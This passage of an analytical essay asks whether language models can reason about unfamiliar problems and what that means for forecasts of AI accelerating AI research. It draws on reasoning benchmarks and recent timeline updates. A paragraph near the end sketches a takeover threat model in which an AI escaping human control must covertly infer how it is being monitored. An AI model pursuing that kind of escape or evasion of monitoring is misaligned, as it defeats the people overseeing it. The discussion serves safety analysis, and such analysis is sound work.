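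These weaknesses may not last long. Several commenters on Sotala's post argued that memory needs no breakthrough, because developers can add a system that stores and retrieves information. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose when a harness preserved the model's reasoning, which lends this argument some support, but those games are far shorter than a year-long project. Test scores also don't measure whether a model, or the person using it, would try to cause harm.

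### Where new reasoning matters most

The best reason to care about these tests is that they bear on whether language models can speed up AI research. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, the introduction to the series of posts that includes *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, notes that many scenarios of very fast progress depend on this. If models help to build better models, which then help even more, progress could accelerate sharply. How far this goes depends on whether models can reason well in unfamiliar areas, where researchers don't yet know which ideas will work.

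Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time on engineering with results that are easy to check, and 20% deciding what to try and working out what the results mean. If AI makes only the engineering ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the engineering were instant, research would be only five times as fast. If AI also makes the other 20% ten times as fast, the whole process becomes ten times as fast. In this example, AI must be able to reason about new problems to speed up research more than fivefold, although a fivefold speedup would already be dramatic.

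Recent forecasts have relied heavily on the engineering part. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes models completing very large programming projects whose results are easy to check. It predicts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because useful AI speeds up AI research.

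Many other experts moved in the same direction. After a period of scepticism in 2025, many of them suddenly began predicting in early 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" was imminent, according to an update to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. Such a swing is a reason not to put much weight on expert opinion at any one moment. But the case for short timelines in these forecasts doesn't depend on Starburst or DiscoverPhysics, because the record of what models can do in software would stand without either test.

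Cheap engineering might also make up for weak judgement, since a system that can test three thousand ideas doesn't need to choose them as well as a researcher who can test only three. One commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* expects progress to come this way, with language models automating the search for a better kind of AI, which then searches more effectively. Another replied that language models are bad at searching in unfamiliar areas. The results of Zhao and colleagues partly support the second commenter, since GPT-5.5 explained hidden laws much less well when their harness picked its experiments at random. But that test limited the number of experiments, and a company with enough computers could run far more.

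Even if today's models fail these tests, powerful AI could arrive sooner than steady extrapolation suggests. Another commenter pointed out that if language models lack some important ingredient, somebody may find it and build a smaller system that competes with the largest ones. Failure on tests of new reasoning is therefore a reason to be less certain about timelines, as well as a reason to lengthen them.

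The first premise is most plausible in takeover scenarios. An AI system that tried to escape human control would be doing something with no successful example in its training data, against people who would change their defences once they noticed. It would have to infer from scattered clues how they were monitoring it, much as a Starburst player infers a law from lists of slopes, and without running experiments that would reveal its attempt. A model that can't find hidden causes in a simulated world would probably be bad at that kind of inference.

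A failed test counts as evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. Anyone who had seen only GPT-5.5's unaided score on DiscoverPhysics would have badly underestimated what the same model could do with Zhao and colleagues' harness.
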